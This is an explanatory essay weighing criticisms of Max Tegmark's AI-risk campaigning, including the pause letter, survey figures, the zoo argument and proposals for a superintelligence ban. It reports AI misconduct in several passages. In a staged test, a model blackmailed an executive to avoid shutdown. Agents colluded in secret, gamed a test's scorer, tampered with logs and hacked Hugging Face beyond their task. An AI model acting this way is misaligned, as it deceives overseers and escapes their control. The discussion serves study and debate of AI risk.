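# Main criticisms of Max Tegmark's AI-risk advocacy and his replies

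## The 2023 pause letter and the charge that warnings advertise the AI companies

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist and machine-learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He spent about 25 years on cosmology and quantum information before turning to AI in the 2010s. He campaigns through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit he co-founded in 2014 and leads. FLI has about 35 staff in the United States and Europe, who lobby governments, organise open letters and grade AI companies on safety.

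Tegmark's main fear is that people will lose control of the machines they build. He explained why in a July 2026 interview for Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. Companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at almost any mental task. Such a system could do AI research better than the companies' own staff, so each version would design the next. This would soon lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost all of these tasks. Tegmark gives the example of zoos, where humans keep less intelligent species in cages. The worst case is human extinction. Campaigners call a risk of extinction, or of an equally permanent catastrophe, an existential risk.

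In its March 2023 pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In March 2026, FLI and a coalition of conservative, progressive, labour and faith groups published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a list of principles for keeping people in charge of AI.

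Since the campaign's first week, critics have objected that an MIT professor who warns that a product may soon overpower humanity also implies that it is astonishingly good. They have built several different arguments on this idea, and Tegmark answers some of them much better than others.

### The letter and Bender's objection

FLI staff wrote the pause letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused nonprofits. Its central premise was that current systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". FLI asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build nonhuman minds that might replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. It wanted the labs to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

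The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* gives a final count of 31,810 signatures for the pause letter. The signers included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bill Gates declined to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and no general pause followed.

The linguist Emily Bender objected to the letter, whose first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper she co-wrote on the risks of large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots. She pointed out that the paper was about existing software and did not discuss hypothetical human-competitive machines. For its central premise, FLI had cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper in which researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, reported "sparks" of AGI in the model. Bender regarded the Microsoft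 paper as fiction and the OpenAI report as advertising copy. In her view, FLI had accepted the companies' description of their product and repeated it as a warning, which helped them sell it. She liked parts of the letter's policy list, including watermarks for synthetic media and legal liability for the people and companies responsible.

Her co-author Margaret Mitchell made a related complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying FLI had treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" in a way that benefited its supporters. Tegmark told Reuters, in reply to the researchers who resented being cited, that a citation meant only that FLI thought they endorsed the sentence that cited them.

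Staff at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute gave a fuller reply in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), under the question "Doesn't your letter just fuel AI hype?" They wrote that AI was already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks, that many leading scientists thought AGI achievable, that commercial labs had made it their stated goal, and that no natural law prevented it. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," they added. For readers who still thought AGI was hype, they listed dangers that did not depend on AGI. For instance, researchers had shown in 2022 that a model meant to design medicines could propose new biochemical weapons.

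The reply is candid but does not really answer Bender. She objected to where the evidence came from, and much of FLI's supporting evidence also came from the AI labs: their stated goals, their leaders' public comments and an OpenAI document about GPT-4. The drug-design experiment is better evidence of danger because it did not depend on a chatbot company's marketing, but it did not concern human-competitive AI.

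### Whether the pause served Musk

Other critics asked who would benefit from a pause. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* noted that Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms in 2018. His foundation was also a major FLI donor. A halt at the level of GPT-4 would have kept OpenAI from advancing while a latecomer caught up.

Tegmark called the idea "quite hilarious" when Reuters put it to him. He said Musk had played no part in drafting the letter and that "This is not about one company." This is consistent with the FAQ, according to which signatories other than the people FLI consulted first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign. Both accounts come from FLI.

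The suspicion about Musk has some logic. The pause would have covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a company with nothing that strong could have kept working. But FLI's staff argued that six months was too short for foreign competitors to catch up, and the same reasoning would apply to Musk. His later conduct added to the suspicion. By April 2024, according to Fortune (2024), he was promoting his own AI, Grok, and predicting that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. This is a fair reason to doubt Musk's motives for signing, but it is weak evidence against Tegmark's motives for writing. And since the labs never paused, nobody gained the supposed advantage.

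### Tegmark's counter-charge in Seoul

Tegmark answered the charge most directly in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, where he argued that the industry instead gains when people play down the danger. The Guardian's *Big Tech Has Distracted the World from the Existential Risk of AI* (2024) quotes him. Governments had set up this series of summits amid alarm about catastrophe, but only one of the three high-level groups in Seoul dealt directly with safety, and it covered everything from privacy breaches to job losses to disaster. Tegmark blamed industry lobbying and compared it with the tobacco industry's. He said the first journal articles linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in 1955, but regulation took until 1980 because the industry worked so hard to distract people.

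He then answered the claim that the AI companies want talk of doom. "It would be quite 4D chess", he said, for someone like Altman to avoid regulation by telling everybody that AI might kill them and then persuading campaigners to sound the alarm. He thought executives felt trapped, like a tobacco boss who would be replaced if he developed a bad conscience. He therefore thought only government standards that bind every company could put safety first.

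This is a persuasive answer to a conspiracy theory, but most critics' arguments don't depend on a conspiracy. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, also starts with the tobacco industry but reaches the opposite conclusion. Cigarette makers responded to inconvenient evidence by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, talk about future catastrophes so that discrimination and deepfakes look small, and so that only the people who build the systems seem fit to manage them. He allows that the executives may have agreed on this in secret, but thinks it more likely that they noticed the story worked and kept telling it, a possibility that Tegmark's chess remark doesn't address.

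The two accounts are also more compatible than either man suggests. A company can talk publicly about extinction while its lobbyists fight rules on bias, extinction risk, or both.

Another version of this charge fits Tegmark poorly. In an essay for the magazine Noema, summarised in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, the digital-humanities lecturer James O'Sullivan observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. Once the public accepts that AGI is inevitable, he argues, it stops asking whether anyone should build it. Tegmark does ask that question. He told Democracy Now! that it is a mistake to ask what will happen, as if people were passive bystanders, when they could decide what they want to happen.

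### Marcus and the "own goal"

The version of this charge most awkward for Tegmark comes from Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University who signed Tegmark's letter and wants far more work on AI safety. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), Marcus argued that "doomers" who announced that AGI was imminent had sped up the race they wanted to slow.

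Marcus argues that the doomers' claims amounted to free publicity for the AI companies, because the doomers were nominally independent of them and had influence in Washington. In his account, the companies grew enormously rich on the promise of AGI, which they had not delivered, and the White House came to believe that language models were critical to the nation's survival. Then Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to OpenAI, which signed what Marcus calls a weak contract full of loopholes. Marcus concludes that governments are now using unreliable software in war. He adds that, as a result of the doomers' claims, people may ignore the warning when real AGI arrives.

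Marcus built an earlier, unpublished draft around a post by Tegmark from the summer of 2025. He reproduces the post as an image without restating it, and calls it "absurd" and typical of what he had heard from many others, though perhaps not of all doomers. His next sentence dismisses "these projections", so he evidently read the post as a forecast. He also reprints a passage from that summer attacking timelines of two to three years, but it does not name Tegmark, and it would be unfair to attribute that timeline to Tegmark from this essay alone.

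Tegmark seems not to have published any reply to Marcus. In a statement of 27 February 2026 on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, he said that people's safety and rights should not depend on what one company decides, and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law. The statement does not address whether people like him helped to cause the dispute.

### Did he overstate what AI could do?

Critics who accuse Tegmark of hype tend to conflate the claim that he exaggerated with the claim that his warnings helped the AI companies. The second claim could be true even if every warning was accurate.

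On the first point, Tegmark has supplied some evidence against his own letter. He co-wrote a paper that scores AI models on their progress towards AGI, defined as doing everything as well as a well-educated human. He told Democracy Now! that GPT-4, the model that prompted the pause letter, was 27% of the way there and GPT-5 was 57%. GPT-4's score makes the phrase "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" look generous, and Bender had reason to complain about it. But the score more than doubled between the two models, which supports the word "becoming".

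Marcus's list of failures from the summer of 2025 can be tested in the same way. He wrote that language models invented facts and could not reliably count letters, tell the time or stick to legal chess moves. He could hardly find any domain where they acted without human intervention, and he saw no evidence that they could outcompete people except in menial work, such as autocomplete for programmers.

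Later evidence has weakened the last two items. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, had broken out of a controlled test and hacked other companies. Tegmark described one agent working at the problem for four and a half days. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to do this, and "autocomplete" describes it poorly. In the same broadcast, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton mentioned a chatbot's original proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which had impressed mathematicians.

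AI agents have made a similar jump in paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent then met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's November 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2 reports that the model scored 41.3%.

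Marcus's complaint about reliability holds up better, since an agent that scores 41.3% still falls short on most of the projects. His prediction was also narrower than his tone suggested. He thought it absurd to expect a fix for every item on the list within 24 to 36 months, a period that ends in the summer of 2027 at the earliest. Tegmark himself said of AGI in July 2026, "We don't have it yet." Tegmark's habit of repeating the same warning lends support to the complaint that he cries wolf. In Seoul he called GPT-4 the canary in the coal mine, and two years later he said the same of OpenAI's runaway agent. But the agent was much more alarming than GPT-4, and a critic who says in late 2026 that Tegmark invented the trend is wrong.

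### Did the warnings help the companies?

The second claim is about cause and effect, so it needs different evidence. For investment, that would be investors' records or testimony showing that campaigners' warnings led them to invest, or a rise in funding that the products' own success cannot explain. Such a rise would be hard to show, because Reuters was already describing a rush of rival products, set off by ChatGPT, in the week of the pause letter. For policy, the evidence would be drafts, minutes or lobbying files showing that talk of extinction displaced a rule about present harms, or that officials cited it as a reason to acquire the technology.

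There is some evidence of this kind for one older group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s. The institute says it introduced two founders of what became Google DeepMind to their first major funder at a conference it organised, and lists this among the effects of its work that it now views with ambivalence or regret. Marcus describes no comparable event with a traceable result for Tegmark. He infers the influence from the order of events and hedges the key causal claim, saying Hegseth was aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype".

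Kayser-Bril offers more evidence, at least for Europe. He notes that a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 left societal collapse out of their lists of AI risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of a statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. By his account, within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

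The sequence is suggestive, and it is the best evidence either critic gives. But it does not separate the effect of the warnings from that of ordinary lobbying or the fear of falling behind America. The Act, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had supported, also survived. FLI's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit* records its final approval in May 2024. In the United States, too, the warnings did not obviously draw attention away from present concerns. GZERO Media observed in 2023 that President Biden had signed an order that did more about immediate problems than the declaration from that autumn's summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, even though he said a *Mission: Impossible* film had deepened his worries about AI.

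Marcus's account of Washington is also hard to reconcile with the views of David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who wanted the technology but rejected the doomers' story about it. In an August 2025 post that the blog New Savanna (2025) reproduced, Sacks dismissed apocalyptic talk outright. "Oppenheimer has left the building," he wrote, and he welcomed the competition among five American companies because it would help the country win the AI race. President Trump's remarks in July 2026, which Democracy Now! broadcast, fit Marcus's account a little better. Trump called AI "bigger than the internet ever was" and said that whoever wins with AI is going to win. But he said he worried about coming second to China, and he mentioned knowing many of the people who run the companies. Those people had spent years telling the world how important their product was, and had far more to gain from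 it than Tegmark did.

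## The dispute over evidence and speculation, 2023 to 2026

While Bender was criticizing the pause letter's sources, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticized its priorities in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023). They agreed with FLI that misinformation, the effect on jobs, and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but thought FLI had picked the wrong version of each.

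FLI feared a flood of machine-made propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that spreading disinformation is harder than writing it, and that capable open models had been around for a while without any prominent disinformation campaign. They worried more about people who trust a chatbot too much. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice, and later found errors in 41. On jobs, they pointed to artists whose work AI companies had used without paying, and to workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic material out of ChatGPT. On safety, they pointed to hacking, since users had already got chatbots to leak confidential details, and an attacker might turn an AI assistant with access to other software against its owner. They argued that a pause on new models would fix none of these problems, and that "sci-fi worries" had diverted attention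 and money from them.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute replied that the two sets of problems "are not mutually exclusive challenges". They listed measures the institute had supported against present harms, including American action on misleading AI claims and the EU's AI Act. A month later, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) said he wanted more attention to bias, surveillance, job losses and a dozen other problems. But he compared refusing to discuss superintelligence because it distracts from these problems to refusing to discuss an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change.

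FLI's list is a good answer to anyone who says its staff don't care about present harms. It is a weaker answer to the worry about attention, because two good causes can compete for lawmakers' limited time. Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, said this happened in California. On the podcast episode Bender and Hanna (2026), *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, she claimed that SB 1047, a vetoed state bill on catastrophic AI risks, had foreclosed policy on discrimination, labour protections and copyright, but she named no measure that failed for this reason. Tegmark's asteroid comparison has a different problem, because astronomers can see an asteroid and calculate its path, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that anyone had comparable evidence of the danger from AI.

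### "Half of AI researchers"

To support his asteroid comparison, Tegmark wrote that, according to a recent survey, half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. The figure came from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), for which AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, emailed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences.

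The Swedish writer Mathias Sundin objected in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that hardly anyone had answered the survey question behind Tegmark's claim. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the Swedish science journalist Maria Gunther made similar objections. AI Impacts had contacted about 4,271 researchers, and 738 replied. Only 162, about 4% of those contacted, answered that question, and 81 of them put the risk at 10% or more. Another 149 answered a broader question about extinction, and their median answer was 5%. Sundin complained that campaigners had chosen the scarier of the two results.

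Tegmark's replies concerned the sampling error, the students among those surveyed and the direction of any bias.

The sampling error is small. For a share near one half, the standard error is 50% divided by the square root of the number of answers, or about 4 points for 162 answers. The usual margin of error is twice that, which gives a range of roughly 42% to 58%. But this formula assumes that the 162 were a random draw from all AI researchers, so it doesn't account for any differences between those who answered and those who ignored the email.

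If AI Impacts had put the question to all 4,271 people, the true share could have been anywhere from about 2% to about 98%, depending on those who did not answer. The lower figure, 81 out of 4,271, assumes they would all have answered below 10%. The higher figure assumes they would all have answered 10% or more.

This calculation wrongly treats Sundin's 4% as a response rate. AI Impacts put the extinction questions to only a random subset of participants, so most of the 738 never saw the one Tegmark used. The response rate was 17%, and random selection makes the 162 a fair sample of the 738. Only the views of the other 83% of those contacted are unknown. If half of the 17% put the risk at 10% or more, the share of all those contacted who would do so is between about 9% and 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range is far too wide to establish "half of AI researchers" without some evidence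 about who declined. Tegmark was right that the bias could run in either direction, though this widens the uncertainty and gives no reason to think the errors cancel out.

Responses to another question in the same survey support him better. By Sundin's count, 559 people estimated the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", and AI Impacts reports that 48% of respondents put it at 10% or higher. So the "half" was not just a chance result from a sample of 162 people. However, a quarter of respondents put the chance at zero, and the average estimate was 24% for an extremely good outcome and 14% for an extremely bad one.

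Tegmark's wording was also too strong. The 162 researchers who answered had estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which would include a future where machines rule everyone. He could fairly have written that about half of them saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad.

### What later surveys found

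AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 on a much larger scale, contacting around 20,000 authors from six publication venues and getting 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered the broader question about extinction or disempowerment. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so Tegmark's "half" is at the top of the range.

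Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few people can have quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so people already worried about AI did not produce the result.

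This answers much, but not all, of the worry about bias. Bender's co-author Margaret Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she had ignored her invitation to the survey. She suspected that it attracted more junior people, who get less email and are more eager to be heard. This bears on Tegmark's point about students. A doctoral student who publishes at a top conference is an AI researcher by any ordinary standard, but a reader who sees the phrase "AI researcher" beside "astronomers" may imagine someone more senior.

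A harder problem is whether anyone can make a useful estimate. Sundin compared the question to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. Grace concedes in her FAQ that experts' forecasts are unreliable and shift with the wording, and that many respondents may have had something other than literal extinction in mind. She also discusses an experiment in which people's estimates of the chance of extinction fell almost a millionfold after researchers gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Although Grace notes that nobody seems to have repeated this result, a true measurement should not change that much with how the question is asked.

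By September 2026, researchers inside the AI companies were giving such estimates in public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that when people in a lab cite a 10% chance of doom, it "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". That seems the right way to read the surveys too. They show that cranks and outsiders are not the only people who worry, which is a large part of what Tegmark needed them for, but they do not establish how likely extinction is.

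### "Certain doom" and the 90% figure

Sundin renewed his criticism a year after the pause letter, in Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition*. He quoted a Swedish radio talk from August 2023 in which Tegmark said he believed AI would "probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon". Sundin wrote that there were no ifs or buts in this, "just the promise of certain doom".

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk* (2024) that "probably" normally expresses uncertainty. He also translated more of the talk, which showed that Tegmark asked what people could do to change direction less than half a minute after the quoted passage. Tegmark later imagined a superintelligence under human control that would cure all diseases and lift everyone out of poverty, and said he campaigned partly to preserve such possibilities.

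Häggström is right about the word, and someone who thought doom certain would have little reason to campaign. But "probably" means more than 50%, which is over five times the 10% in Tegmark's statistic and over ten times the usual median. Tegmark therefore needed other support for that claim.

The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the danger of all-powerful systems before releasing them. Physicists including Arthur Compton had made a similar calculation before the first nuclear test in 1945, to estimate the odds that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Tegmark had done his own calculation and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

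The demand is one of his better answers to the charge of speculation, because the people who want to build superintelligence would have to show their working so that others could check it. His own estimate, a 90% chance of a threat rather than of extinction, is much less persuasive. The physicists could use established nuclear physics, but nobody has a superintelligence to measure, so the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how capable it would be and how well people could supervise it.

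### The zoo argument

In spring 2026 Tegmark made his case without numbers, using his zoo example on a panel hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Companies are trying to build billions of agents that are vastly smarter than people.
2. When one species is much smarter than another, the smarter one ends up in control.
3. Nobody has worked out how to control such agents.
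4. So if companies release them anyway, people will lose control.

Bender and Hanna played the clip on their podcast with Nathalie Maréchal, a technology-policy researcher. All three think superintelligence is imaginary, so they reject the first step, but Hanna's main objection was to the second. She doubted that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, or that greater intelligence is why one creature dominates another. She said humans built the cages because they like to cage things. Bender added that many viruses and bacteria can kill us although they aren't intelligent.

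These are good objections to the second step as it stands. The zoo is a single example, and it involves a species with peculiar appetites. The bacteria example shows that being smarter does not guarantee control, but this does not reassure anyone worried that something will kill us.

Tegmark does not appear to have answered the podcast, but he had already published a better version of the argument. He wrote in 2023 that people drove the West African black rhino extinct because they were smarter and had other uses for its habitat and horns, not because they hated rhinos. He argued that a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, because both would help it reach the goal. In this version, a conflict over resources is enough to lead to human harm, even if the superintelligence has no wish to dominate.

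The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026) reports that he took the same line in an October 2026 interview with the science communicator Brian Keating. He said that people keep horses because they find them useful or like them, but destroy ants that get in the way. If robots wanted to cover California with data centres, he argued, residents who defended their homes would become an obstacle. He complained that people who expect humans to stay in charge never explain how they would control billions of faster and smarter machines.

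This answers Hanna's point about caging, and it also makes the argument depend on whether future systems will have open-ended goals and resist attempts to stop them. For evidence, Tegmark told the Sanders panel about an experiment in which an AI learned that it would be shut down at 5 p.m., found emails revealing an executive's affair and threatened to expose him. Bender called this interactive fiction, in which Anthropic's model had produced text to suit the story. A staged scene is indeed weak evidence of how often a model would do this in real life. But writing a threat comes closer to making one when the model can send real emails.

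Maréchal objected that Sanders's panel had attributed agency to a "completely made-up, future sentient being" and so overlooked the responsibility of the people who build, sell and profit from AI. When people discuss nuclear weapons, she said, everyone understands that humans decide how many to build and whether to use them.

This criticism is unfair to Tegmark's conclusions. We can fear a technology and still blame the people who release it, and his demands are all addressed to companies and governments. The criticism is fairer when applied to his vocabulary. He told Keating that we should think of superintelligence as a new species and not simply as a tool, since it could maintain its own complexity and copy itself. But a computer virus can do much the same, and we still hold whoever wrote it responsible.

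### The Hugging Face break-in as evidence

In the Keating interview, Tegmark cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to support his talk of a new species. He said the agents involved had discovered one another, cooperated, suspected each other of cheating and quarrelled. He returned to the subject on 13 November in *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control*, an episode of his Future of Life Institute's podcast.

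*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best outside account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote it after spending six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR. OpenAI requested the study. It also limited the study to the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune notes in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very difficult hacking test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Greenblatt (2026) writes that they developed a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and also tried to tamper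 with logs. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort.

Sceptics blame OpenAI. Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that the company had not properly restricted the agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, compares the experiment to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the motorway and hoping one avoids crashing long enough to win a contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on like this.

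Negligence is a convincing explanation, but it barely weakens Tegmark's case, since he has long said that competition makes companies careless. The incident also gives him evidence he lacked, because the blackmail story came from a staged test, while these agents worked together against their developer's wishes and broke into a real company. That supports the third step of the zoo argument. It equally supports Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 warning that language models connected to other software would become a security problem.

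We can learn much less about extinction from the incident. The agents were trying to beat a test, and there is no sign in these accounts that they wanted to rule anyone. They also depended on OpenAI's computers. The agent that set up the message board handed its work to a better-resourced successor as its own computing budget ran down. It is unsettling that a project could outlive the agent that began it in this way, but people were still paying for the computers. To threaten humanity's survival, an AI would have to keep itself running despite determined efforts to switch it off, and be able to kill or disempower billions of people.

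Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, in her personal view, the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one we get. She seems right that it was a major warning shot. The break-in is strong evidence that a leading company could not reliably control the agents it already had, but only weak evidence for Tegmark's "probably".

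## From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence, and whether either could be enforced

Even people who share Tegmark's fears can doubt that any government could act on them. This objection has become harder to answer as he has asked for more. A six-month pause needed a handful of companies to cooperate, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to last for years, hold in every country and apply to something nobody has built yet.

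### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The pause letter called for a halt that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the labs refused. It did not explain how anyone would know, before training finished, that a model would be more powerful than GPT-4. In an FAQ a few days later, Future of Life Institute staff suggested measuring the computation used in a training run, which they said most researchers considered a good proxy for a model's power. A pause could then cover every run above some threshold. They also wanted oversight of large pools of computing hardware, and stressed that the pause concerned only "a very small pool of actors".

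This was a sensible start, because a big training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide from an inspector. But FLI named no threshold, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out how much computing power was used to train it, so in March 2023 an outsider could not have known exactly which training runs the pause would cover.

Any fixed limit also weakens as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations and some dangerous ability takes 10^26 today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, which is only an assumption, it drops below the limit in about 2.1 years. If it halves each year, that takes about 3.3 years, and if it falls tenfold, one year. A regulator can keep lowering the limit, but each cut covers more universities and small firms, and FLI had reassured people that the pause would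 restrict very few.

Tegmark gave another reason for doubt, perhaps unintentionally, in his essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He predicted that the first AGI would combine a language model with long-term memory, databases and other tools, and would call the model many times to produce its answers. If so, two companies could train identical models under the limit and build very different systems from them. A limit on training also does not restrict how many copies of a model a company runs, and the Hugging Face attack was alarming partly because so many agents worked together.

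### The Asilomar precedent

When asked whether the pause had a precedent, FLI's staff pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. Biologists had stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, for fear of the hazards. At Asilomar, scientists and government experts agreed to prohibit certain experiments and designed rules for doing others safely. FLI credits the meeting with later "huge progress in biotechnology".

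Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to pause their research and resume it under rules. But most of those biologists worked at universities on public grants, so when the US National Institutes of Health turned the conclusions into guidelines in 1976, it could enforce them by withholding money. Genentech, which commercialized recombinant DNA, was founded the same year, so the pause came before there was much of a market to lose. The AI labs of 2023 already had customers, investors and rivals, and no funding agency could cut off their funding.

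FLI's staff partly acknowledged this. They thought the labs would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. This explains why a lab might welcome a pause, but not how to get one. Some companies did later make conditional promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause or delay new models if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and that Meta and OpenAI made similar commitments in 2025. Sanders thinks the breakouts of summer 2026 should have triggered these promises, and complains that none of the companies took meaningful steps to honour them.

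### The terms of the 2025 statement

In October 2025 FLI dropped the six-month term and issued a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence that would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and a broad consensus among scientists that developers would build it safely and keep it under control. FLI did not specify which systems count as superintelligence, whose agreement would make a consensus, how to measure buy-in, or who would decide whether both conditions had been met.

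Dean Ball pressed these points the following month in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and then moved to a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he thought some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years, but he put the chance of AI seizing the world and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%.

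Ball's main objection was that a statute banning superintelligence would have to define it, and any definition would also cover things people want. He imagined a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, made a century of scientific progress in a decade, outperformed every lawyer and programmer, and sped up AI research. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it inherently dangerous. He feared that in practice lawmakers would allow GPT-6 and ban GPT-7 for being too scary. Researchers would then have to build at least large parts of GPT-7 to learn whether it was safe, so the government would authorise one group to do so. That group would have a monopoly, which Ball also considered dangerous.

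Tegmark replied that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". He argued that before the United States banned child pornography, people agreed that they wanted some kind of ban, and experts then worked out what counted as a child and as pornography. He cited a poll in which 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, and he hoped that if the public knew this, lawmakers would be pushed to work out the details.

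This is a fair defence of a petition, since few petitions could serve as statutes. The comparison is less helpful for defining superintelligence. Legislators who argued over the age of a child were deciding how to classify familiar cases, whereas there is no superintelligence yet against which to test a draft law.

### An "FDA for AI"

Tegmark also had a more practical answer, which was that the law need not define superintelligence at all. His model is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American agency that approves medicines. Applied to AI, it would work as follows:

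1. Lawmakers name the harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government.
2. If plausible experts think a system could cause such a harm, its maker has to show with numbers that the risk is acceptably small.
3. Independent experts with no money at stake weigh the risks against the benefits.
4. They approve the system, or tell the company to come back when it has a better case.

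He illustrated this with thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that, he said, caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. He argued that banning only drugs that do this would have been foolish, because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead, and that regulators should make companies measure every side effect.

His account of thalidomide is badly wrong. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data and never let it onto the market. The true story suits his argument better, because Kelsey needed only the power to refuse a company that had not shown its drug was safe, not a specific rule about missing limbs.

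Ball doubted that the model would carry over. Aviation regulators do not ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash, he said. They ask for positive facts about its parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, and about how the manufacturer manages risk. He could not see what the equivalent facts would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that governments mostly care about the overall figure, such as flight hours per failure, and can let companies decide how to reach it. He gave the example of nuclear reactors, whose builders must show that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years. (In *The Hopium Wars* he had put the limit at 0.0001% a year, which is once in a million years.)

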